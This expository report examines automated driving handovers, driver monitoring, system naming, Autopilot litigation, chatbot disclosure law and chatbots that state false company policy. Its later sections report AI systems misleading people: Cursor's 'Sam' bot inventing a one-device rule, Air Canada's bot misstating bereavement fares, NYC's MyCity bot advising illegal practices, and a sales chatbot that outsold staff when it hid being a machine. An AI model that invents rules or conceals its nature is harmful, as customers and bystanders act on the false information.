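Urgency has the largest effect in the table, and this effect makes takeover time a poor measure of safety. Drivers with more time take longer because they can check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they start to steer. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average. A very short takeover time often means that the driver was in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with short time budgets or demanding tasks reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. They conclude that designers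 should try to give drivers enough time, for example with longer-range sensors, and should not treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself.

How much time a driver needs to take back control remains uncertain. One earlier review described less than 7 seconds as insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another described 10 seconds as adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to set a figure because their data are averages, while collisions depend on the slowest drivers. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed more than 38 seconds. Some participants in other experiments never responded, and the published averages exclude them.

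Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to react than on the road. The simulator's realism made no measurable difference to takeover times, but the direction of the reported effects is still more trustworthy than the exact number of seconds.

### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3 automation on motorways. The rules came into force in January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but the 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

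The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It sets out roughly this sequence:

1. The car shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and cuts off films and other entertainment on its own screens.
2. It keeps driving, though it may slow down.
3. Within four seconds it must intensify the warning, which from then on has to include something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.
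4. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

After a severe failure, the car may start to stop immediately instead of waiting for the driver to respond. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. At a constant 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres during a ten-second wait, then another 139 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the request would have to come at least 472 metres before the exit.

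The ten seconds are not guaranteed when there is an obstacle ahead, because the regulation only requires the car to detect obstacles at a distance it would cover in much less than ten seconds at motorway speeds. The stopping distances below assume braking at 5 m/s², the rate the regulation uses to set its detection ranges.

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 s | Required detection range | Distance needed to stop |
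|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 46 m | 28 m |
| 90 km/h | 250 m | 75 m | 63 m |
| 120 km/h | 333 m | 130 m | 111 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 150 m | 130 m |

At 120 km/h, a car that only just meets the standard detects a stationary lorry about four seconds before reaching it. It can stop in time only if it brakes almost at once, so it can't wait ten seconds for the driver to take over. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for emergency braking and swerving while it is in control. The driver gets ten seconds only when the car can safely continue for that long.

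Before and during a handover, the car also has to check that the driver is available. It must detect at least two signs of this, such as blinking and head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it gives a warning and issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. A Level 2 car's driver monitoring system (sensors that judge whether the driver is attending to the road, and the warnings they trigger) is instead meant to make sure that the driver watches the road all the time.

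### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a driver misjudges which of a car's functions are active. For example, a driver may switch off automated driving by touching the brake and assume that the car is still steering. The driver's trust in each function may be reasonable, so better knowledge of the car's general abilities would not prevent a mistake about which one is running.

Regulation 157 requires a car that is driving itself to show a dedicated symbol and an easily visible signal near the driver's line of sight to the road. When automated driving ends, the symbol disappears, and the car makes a sound unless it already made one with the takeover request. The car may not switch automatically to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed, because a driver who felt it still steering could easily think nothing had changed. It may, however, reduce its steering support gradually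 so that the driver can get used to the wheel.

The rules also guard against hasty takeovers. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel ends automated driving only if the car can also confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Turning the wheel firmly enough also overrides the system, but the car can reduce or block an input that it predicts will cause an immediate collision. These requirements address the quality of a takeover more directly than a timer alone would, though a driver can look at the road without understanding what is happening on it.

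### Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz built its Drive Pilot system around the same idea. In *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), written before the system went on sale, the company promises that the system will not rely on the driver to manage an urgent and dangerous situation. The driver can take back control at any time but may not sleep or leave the seat. Good Morning America reports that if the driver ignores a takeover request for ten seconds, the car brakes to a stop in its lane and turns on its hazard lights. It then makes an emergency call and unlocks the doors for rescuers.

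A founding director of the Institute of Transportation Studies at the University of California, Davis, told Good Morning America that he was sceptical of giving American drivers a Level 3 car, because "a lot can happen in 10 seconds". Drive Pilot stays in control during those seconds, so the objection is not decisive. The stop is a stronger worry, because a stationary car in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, though less so in the slow queues for which Mercedes first designed the system.

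Those narrow conditions hurt Drive Pilot commercially. It went on sale in Germany in May 2022 with a 60 km/h limit, which Mercedes later raised to 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. In the United States it worked at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) on approved motorways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reported in January that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon.

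Mercedes gave weak demand and high production costs as the reasons. WardsAuto also cites the difficulty of getting state-by-state approval in the US, and auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* reports that the old hardware lacked the computing power for speeds above 95 km/h. According to S&P Global (2026), BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its own in 2025. None of these explanations involves drivers failing to take over safely, so the withdrawals provide little evidence about whether the ten-second design works.

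Reports differ on what Mercedes will do next. In *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, Perez took an interview with the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, to mean that it would skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, where cars need no supervision within their operating conditions. Auto.cz, describing the same interview, notes that Burzer has also spoken of a new Level 3 version as a possible step in the coming years. Mercedes says this version should reach 130 km/h but has set no date for it.

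For now, Mercedes is offering a Level 2 system that also works in cities. It helps on many more journeys, but the driver has to supervise it again. The driver also loses the guaranteed ten seconds' notice before having to act, because they should already be watching the road.

### The Xiaomi crash

A crash in China shows how little time a driver can have to take back control. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with a Level 2 system engaged. Roadworks had closed its lane. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, and three young women died.

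Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data a few days later. It showed a warning to hold the steering wheel about eight minutes before the crash. The system later warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car, and the driver took over about a second after that. The car crashed two to four seconds after the obstacle warning, at a speed Xiaomi put at about 97 km/h.

If the timeline is right, the driver took over much faster than the average in the experiments, but the time budget was too short. At 116 km/h, a car travels between 64 and 129 metres in two to four seconds. A car that starts braking hard after one second needs about 97 metres to stop, so we cannot tell from the published times whether perfect braking would have prevented the crash. The recorded brake pedal position was below 40%, but a driver who has just looked up may need that first second to work out whether to steer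 or stop.

The timeline is Xiaomi's account of its own product, not an official finding about the cause. Xiaomi said that it had given the data to the police and would cooperate with them. The timeline does not show where the driver was looking. A Level 2 system requires the driver to watch the road at all times, and someone who had done so might have seen the roadworks before the car detected them, but a design that depends on this leaves no margin for error when the driver is not watching.

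### Tesla's low-visibility warnings

A takeover request can come late because the car hasn't detected that the driver needs to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) over this concern. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* explains that FSD relies on cameras alone and is supposed to warn the driver when fog, dust or glare reduces the cameras' visibility.

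NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crash reports, including one in which a Tesla hit and killed a pedestrian. In 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which now covers nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the agency found evidence that FSD failed to detect poor visibility and gave no alert until just before impact. In several crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

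These findings are preliminary. The upgrade means that NHTSA thinks the problem may be real and significant, but it can still close the case without finding a defect, or seek a recall. Tesla told the agency that a software update would have affected about three of the nine crashes, leaving about six unchanged. NHTSA says that failures occurred both before and after updates. Tesla also acknowledged that limits in its data may have led it to report too few crashes.

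A driver using Tesla's Level 2 system has to watch the road whether or not a warning appears. But a blinded camera is much harder for the driver to notice than fog, and the absence of a warning may seem to confirm that the car is coping when low sun has blinded one. The breast-screening readers who missed more cancers when the AI left those cancers unmarked were in a similar position. A louder or better-placed warning wouldn't help, because the system has to detect its poor vision before it can warn the driver. A designer could instead make the system slow the car or not engage when it can't confirm that its cameras have a clear view.

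### When the driver overrides the car

In July 2026, National Transportation Safety Board investigators said the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). NHTSA was also investigating the crash.

The statement helps establish who was controlling the car, but not why the crash happened. An override is appropriate if the car is making a mistake, and underreliance if the car was about to do the right thing. It may be neither if the driver pressed a pedal by accident. A driver can also override one function while another stays active. For instance, pressing the accelerator in a car that is steering itself may leave the driver responsible for speed and the car for direction, which can lead to mode confusion.

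To tell these possibilities apart, investigators need to know which control the driver used, what the system was doing at that moment and what information it had given the driver. Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to log whether an override came from the steering, the brake or the accelerator, and when the car issued a takeover request. It does not cover Level 2 systems like FSD. The logged times need only be accurate to within a second, in which a car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres, and a log can't show what the driver believed.

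### Waymo's queue in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to hand control to. When a situation is unclear, the car can send a remote assistant a question, such as whether a lane is open. The answer guides the software, which keeps driving the car. A slow answer is therefore much less dangerous than a slow takeover at motorway speed, as long as the car can wait somewhere safe.

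On 20 December 2025 a power cut left a large part of San Francisco without traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog. The company acknowledged that delayed answers had added to the congestion.

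Suppose 20 assistants answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but if a blackout raises this to 100, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait a quarter of an hour. On ordinary days, cars need help at different times for different reasons, which keeps the load steady. In a blackout, many need help at once, so staffing based on the daily average leaves too few assistants when demand is highest.

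This explanation comes from Waymo itself, but a company has little reason to invent a backlog that reflects badly on it. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was smaller, and would adapt them to its present size. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer requests would shorten the queue, just as a higher threshold reduces sepsis alerts, but would also remove a human check. How much that would reduce safety depends on how often the assistants had changed what a car was about to do rather than simply agreed with it.

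## What users are told a system is and can do

People form expectations of a system before they use it. A car buyer has usually heard the driving system's name and may have seen it advertised. A customer who opens a chat window sees a name and perhaps a face before typing anything. Companies shape these expectations by what they say about a system's capability, limits and identity.

Stated capability is what names and advertising lead people to believe a system can do. Users usually encounter it first, in an easily remembered form. Stated limits are the conditions and duties set out in manuals, warnings and disclaimers. They tend to come later and in more detail, often when the user wants to get started. Stated identity is whether the company tells users that they are dealing with a machine. Customers who think a person is replying may assume that person can check with a colleague or make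 an exception to a rule.

What drivers are told about an automated system can change how they drive. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes a German experiment in which drivers read material designed either to raise or to lower their trust in a simulated Level 3 car. Drivers who read the trust-raising version looked away from the road for longer and were less likely to step in when the automation's performance was doubtful. In a critical handover, they responded more slowly and were more likely to crash.

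### What drivers infer from "Autopilot"

Tesla has sold Level 2 systems under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", although the driver must supervise both. After investigating a fatal crash, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board warned in 2017 that drivers might conclude from the name "autopilot" that they need not pay attention. *What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey report by the American motoring organisation AAA, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. AAA grouped the names together, so this is weak evidence about Tesla's in particular.

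*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) compared the names of five driver-assistance systems in a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random. Interviewers did not mention the brands or describe the systems, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *IIHS Report*. When asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. For every other behaviour in the survey, the share of drivers who considered it safe was also highest for Autopilot.

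Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people asked about Autopilot were more reckless. But many of them had probably heard of Autopilot from Tesla's publicity or the news, while few would have recognised a name like "Traffic Jam Assist". The survey therefore measured the combined effect of the word and its reputation.

Owners' attitudes do not follow the names so neatly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) gives the results:

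| System | Allows long periods of hands-free driving | Users comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | Yes | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | No | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | No | 12% |

In Teoh's survey, fewer people associated hands-free driving with the name Super Cruise than with some other names, yet Super Cruise users were the most likely to treat their car as self-driving. They had used a car that let them take their hands off the wheel, and television adverts for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. The three groups of users also differed in age and sex. A name is evidently one of several influences on how drivers treat a car, and what the car allows them to do may matter more once they have owned it for a while.

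### Whether a warning can correct a name

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). The president of IIHS, a critic of the Autopilot name, accepted part of this in 2019, saying that Tesla's manual clearly described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature but that the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody" (Insurance Journal, 2019).

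More frequent reminders could help any drivers who never read the warning, but would do less for those who have read it and still overestimate the car. Singer and Jenness's experiment is relevant to the second group. Their 90 participants learned to use the same Level 2 system in the same car. Half knew it as "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat material about what it could do and how much work it would save them. The others knew it as "DriveAssist" and received material that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information. Participants then drove with the system on a motorway for about 35 minutes.

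Nearly everyone understood the most important instruction, that they had to pay attention all the time. This supports Tesla's defence, since people understood it despite the more ambitious name. But Global Fleet Management reports that 45% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13% of the DriveAssist group. With about 45 people in each group, that is roughly 20 people against 6. The AutonoDrive group also tended to be more confident in the system, including in areas the material had not covered.

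These differences often remained after participants drove the car. In some cases, participants became more confident that the system could handle situations it could not, perhaps because nothing had gone wrong in 35 minutes of driving.

Drivers can know that they must watch the road and still misjudge the danger of looking away. The instruction "Keep your eyes on the road" doesn't tell them what the car will fail to do if they look away. Someone who believes that the car will brake for anything in its path may treat the instruction as a formality. A warning that the car may not brake for a stationary lorry would address that mistaken belief directly.

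The experiment changed the name, tone and emphasis together, so the name alone may have had a smaller effect. The researchers also asked participants how comfortable they would be with a phone, but did not observe them using one. A stronger test would give every group the same name but vary the warnings, then repeat this with a different name.

Drivers can also forget warnings. Singer and Jenness describe a study in which 15 people drove ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Participants tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but had not encountered on the road. In an earlier simulator study of the same technology, 51 people each read a description that was accurate, omitted potential problems or included problems that did not exist. Their beliefs tended to become more accurate as they drove. Experience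 can correct a false description if the system fails often enough for the driver to see it happen. The most dangerous failures of a good Level 2 system are rare, so a driver may have forgotten the warning by the time one occurs.

### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over its marketing in July 2022. The DMV argued in its *Accusation* (2022) that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" amounted to a claim that the cars could drive themselves. It also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips that required nothing of the person in the driver's seat. Tesla had published a disclaimer that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous, but the DMV argued that a disclaimer that contradicts the name is itself misleading and does not cure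 the violation.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and agreed that the names were misleading. According to the Daily Dot, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention". Electrek (2026) reports that the judge also placed the names in a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

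The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) records that in December the department adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing and avoided suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

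The new name puts the limit next to the claim, so a buyer will almost always see both. The two still conflict, and it is unclear which one drivers will believe. Researchers could test this cheaply with Teoh's method, by asking some drivers about the old name and others about the new one. Comparing crashes before and after the change in California would be less informative, because Tesla also dropped its basic Autopilot package from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in January 2026.

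Tesla sued the DMV that February, asking a Los Angeles court to vacate the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla says the DMV never proved that buyers were confused, and that it is "impossible" to buy one of its cars without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the systems are not fully autonomous (Engadget, *Tesla sues California DMV after it banned the term 'Autopilot'*).

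The complaint about proof is partly justified, because most people in Teoh's survey had no experience of Level 2 systems and had not gone through Tesla's sales process. It applies less to the Autopilot users in the IIHS survey. If buyers cannot avoid Tesla's warnings, most of these owners had presumably seen them, yet 42% were still comfortable treating the car as self-driving. Some may have bought their cars second-hand or before Tesla adopted its present wording, so the survey is not conclusive, but it suggests that showing people a warning is not enough.

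Customers who seek compensation may have to prove more than a regulator does. In a separate case, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decertified a class action over claims that Teslas could fully drive themselves. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court found no proof that all the class members had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether the statement was true.

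### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla owed $243 million: $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, 2026). The compensatory damages are Tesla's share of the victims' losses. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so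 most of the total does not measure how much Tesla contributed to the crash.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where it blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). At trial, Tesla had stressed that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The victims' side responds that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

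Business groups and state attorneys general have backed Tesla's appeal, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists as pending. The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would create a duty to fit cars with non-standard features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). That limit would reduce punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

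The 33% of responsibility that the jury assigned to Tesla covers everything it held against the company, including the alleged defects, so nobody can tell how much was due to the name Autopilot. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake, which is the kind of belief a warning would have had to correct. A driver who expects this can accept that he must watch the road and still think the car will keep him safe when he reaches for a phone.

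### Watson for Oncology

Companies can also promise hospitals more than the evidence supports. In the 2010s IBM used the fame of its Watson computer, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to market Watson for Oncology, software that recommended cancer treatments. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained the software partly on invented patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations.

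Much of the published evidence comes from studies of how often Watson agreed with doctors. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) found that it agreed with a panel of specialists in India in 93% of 638 cases. A case counted as agreement if Watson listed the panel's treatment either as recommended or as one to consider. Such a study cannot show that patients benefit, because the software changes nothing when it agrees with the specialists, and the study does not establish who was right when they disagree. IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business in 2022.

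### Telling customers they are talking to a machine

Customers' behaviour can depend on whether they are told that a chatbot is a machine, as well as on what it can do. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human worker or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not reveal that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it revealed this at the start of the call, purchases were almost 80% lower.

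Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Fewer sales were lost when the disclosure came later, or when the customer had used AI before. The same chatbot could match good salespeople, so the company could reasonably see the lost sales as underreliance. But a purchase isn't necessarily right for the customer. Someone who doesn't need a loan loses nothing by hanging up on a machine selling one, and the experiment did not measure whether buyers were better off.

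Making a chatbot seem human raises expectations even if nobody claims that it is a person. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic and colleagues analysed conversations from a telecommunications company and ran four experiments on chatbots with human features such as names and faces. Customers who arrived angry were less satisfied with a human-like bot than with a plainer one, thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. Other customers did not react this way. The researchers argue that people expect more competence from a human-like bot, and that angry customers respond worse when it falls short. Giving a complaints bot a human face may therefore further annoy customers who are already angry.

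These studies predate today's language models, which can pass for people much more easily. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a model, and decide which was which. Participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Users can no longer count on being able to tell whether they are talking to a person, and a human name, such as the "Sam" used by the software company Cursor's support bot, makes it even harder.

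Telling people that AI was involved in a message sometimes changes how they respond to it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 participants medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed that an AI had been involved, even if a doctor had been involved too. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labelling them as AI-written made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. The results may differ because readers can judge an argument on its merits but have to take much medical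 advice on trust.

A company with a good chatbot therefore has a commercial reason to conceal that it is a chatbot, and can argue that this helps customers who would otherwise reject correct answers. But concealment would help a bad chatbot just as much, and it keeps customers from knowing what mistakes to expect. A language model can invent a refund rule in the same confident tone it uses for a real one, and a customer who knows this has a reason to check the company's website before paying.

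A chatbot that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time can both say "I am an AI", so this disclosure alone does not help users judge how much to rely on either. People may respond by trusting every answer a little less, which reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. A more useful opening message would also state what the system can and cannot do. For example, an airline's chatbot might say that it is automated, that it can change a booking, and that it cannot approve a refund. The customer would then know which answers to rely on and when to ask for an employee.

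### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has imposed disclosure duties on companies since 2 August 2026. It divides these duties between providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally.

| Who | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI |
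| Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video | Mark the output in a form that software can detect |
| Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell the people exposed to it |
| Deployers of deepfakes, or of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that an AI generated or altered the content |

Generative systems already on the market have a few more months to comply with the marking duty. The other duties apply now, with exceptions such as certain law enforcement uses. Text also needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

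The first duty matters most for customer service. It does not apply when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. This exception probably covers a cartoon robot that introduces itself as a virtual assistant, but not a fluent reply signed with a human first name. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, so the delayed disclosure that preserved some sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment would generally breach the rule.

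Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require a chatbot to state how accurate it is or which requests it can handle. A company can comply by telling customers that its assistant is an AI, even if the assistant then gives a customer a wrong answer about a refund.

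## Chatbots that state false company policy

An airline's chatbot can fail a customer in several ways. It can give a false answer on a subject it is meant to cover, such as the deadline for claiming a refund. It can answer outside its remit by advising on a subject the airline never meant it to cover, such as flying after surgery, even if the advice is sound. It can also exceed its authority by doing something only an employee may do, such as issuing a large refund.

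False answers and unauthorised actions can overlap. A bot that writes "I have approved your refund" when it has not done so has given a false answer about an action. Unauthorised actions have become a more practical concern as companies adopt AI agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a booking or payment system. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) points out that such an agent produces a sequence of consequential actions as well as a conversation.

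### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes in unusual detail how a customer lost money by believing a chatbot. The tribunal operates online and resolves certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's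 website where the policy excluded requests made after travel.

Moffatt also phoned an Air Canada employee, who said the fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a customer could claim that fare afterwards. Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an Air Canada representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

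The tribunal treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that can arise when a seller does not take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Moffatt had to prove five things:

| Element | How the claim met it |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | The airline was providing a service to a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The bot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page |
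| It made the statement negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the bot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the bot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Comparing the bot to an employee would hardly have helped Air Canada, since companies are generally responsible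 for what their employees tell customers at work.

Air Canada's better argument was that Moffatt should not have relied on the chatbot's answer, because it linked to the page with the correct rule. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The link may have made the answer more convincing, since people expect a link to support the sentence that contains it. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by strategy rather than outcome. By that standard Moffatt did nothing unreasonable, because the answer came from the company that set the rule, the subject was routine, and nothing about the answer looked odd.

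The decision mentions no warning that the bot could be wrong, and Moffatt had apparently not read the page that contradicted it. A customer who had seen a prominent warning or read that page would have a weaker case for relying on the bot. But a company that invites customers to ask its bot about fares would struggle to argue that they should not believe its answers.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid for the two flights and what they would have cost at the bereavement fare, so the airline in effect had to grant the discount the bot had described.

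The decision does not bind any court because it is a small-claims ruling, and a better-prepared defence might have fared better. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could override a chatbot's answer.

The decision also does not establish how the bot worked, because Air Canada gave no information about its technology. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply, which included formatting and a link, could easily have been text that an employee wrote in advance. Even so, people often cite the case as an example of hallucination, in which a language model produces a plausible but false statement. If an employee did write the reply, correcting that text would have solved the problem. When a language model composes each reply afresh, the company has no single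 text to correct, and the bot may answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

### Cursor's invented rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that the software was logging them out when they switched between devices. When one of them asked customer support, an AI bot called "Sam" replied by email that Cursor worked with one device per subscription as "a core security feature", eWeek reports, but the company had no such rule.

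The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". According to Ars Technica (2025), a change to session security caused the logouts. The company refunded the customer and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

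Cursor's users had a harder time checking what they were told than Moffatt, who had a page with the correct rule. They had no published policy to compare with the email, and its absence proved little because the company might have just introduced the rule. The invented rule also explained exactly what they were seeing. A programmer who needed several devices and cancelled because of the email made a sensible decision based on false information. Labelling the email as an AI reply would not have told customers that the rule was false.

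The false answer also harmed the company more than no answer would have. Customers will probably wait for a fix if they are told the logouts are a fault, but they may leave if told the logouts are deliberate.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand its rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. The following March, The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the bot told landlords they did not have to accept tenants who paid with housing vouchers. It also said that businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for refusing tenants with vouchers.

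Following such advice could expose a business owner to a penalty, but it would also harm people who had never used the bot, such as a waiter whose employer keeps the tips or a tenant whom a landlord turns away. These people would have no chance to check the bot's answer.

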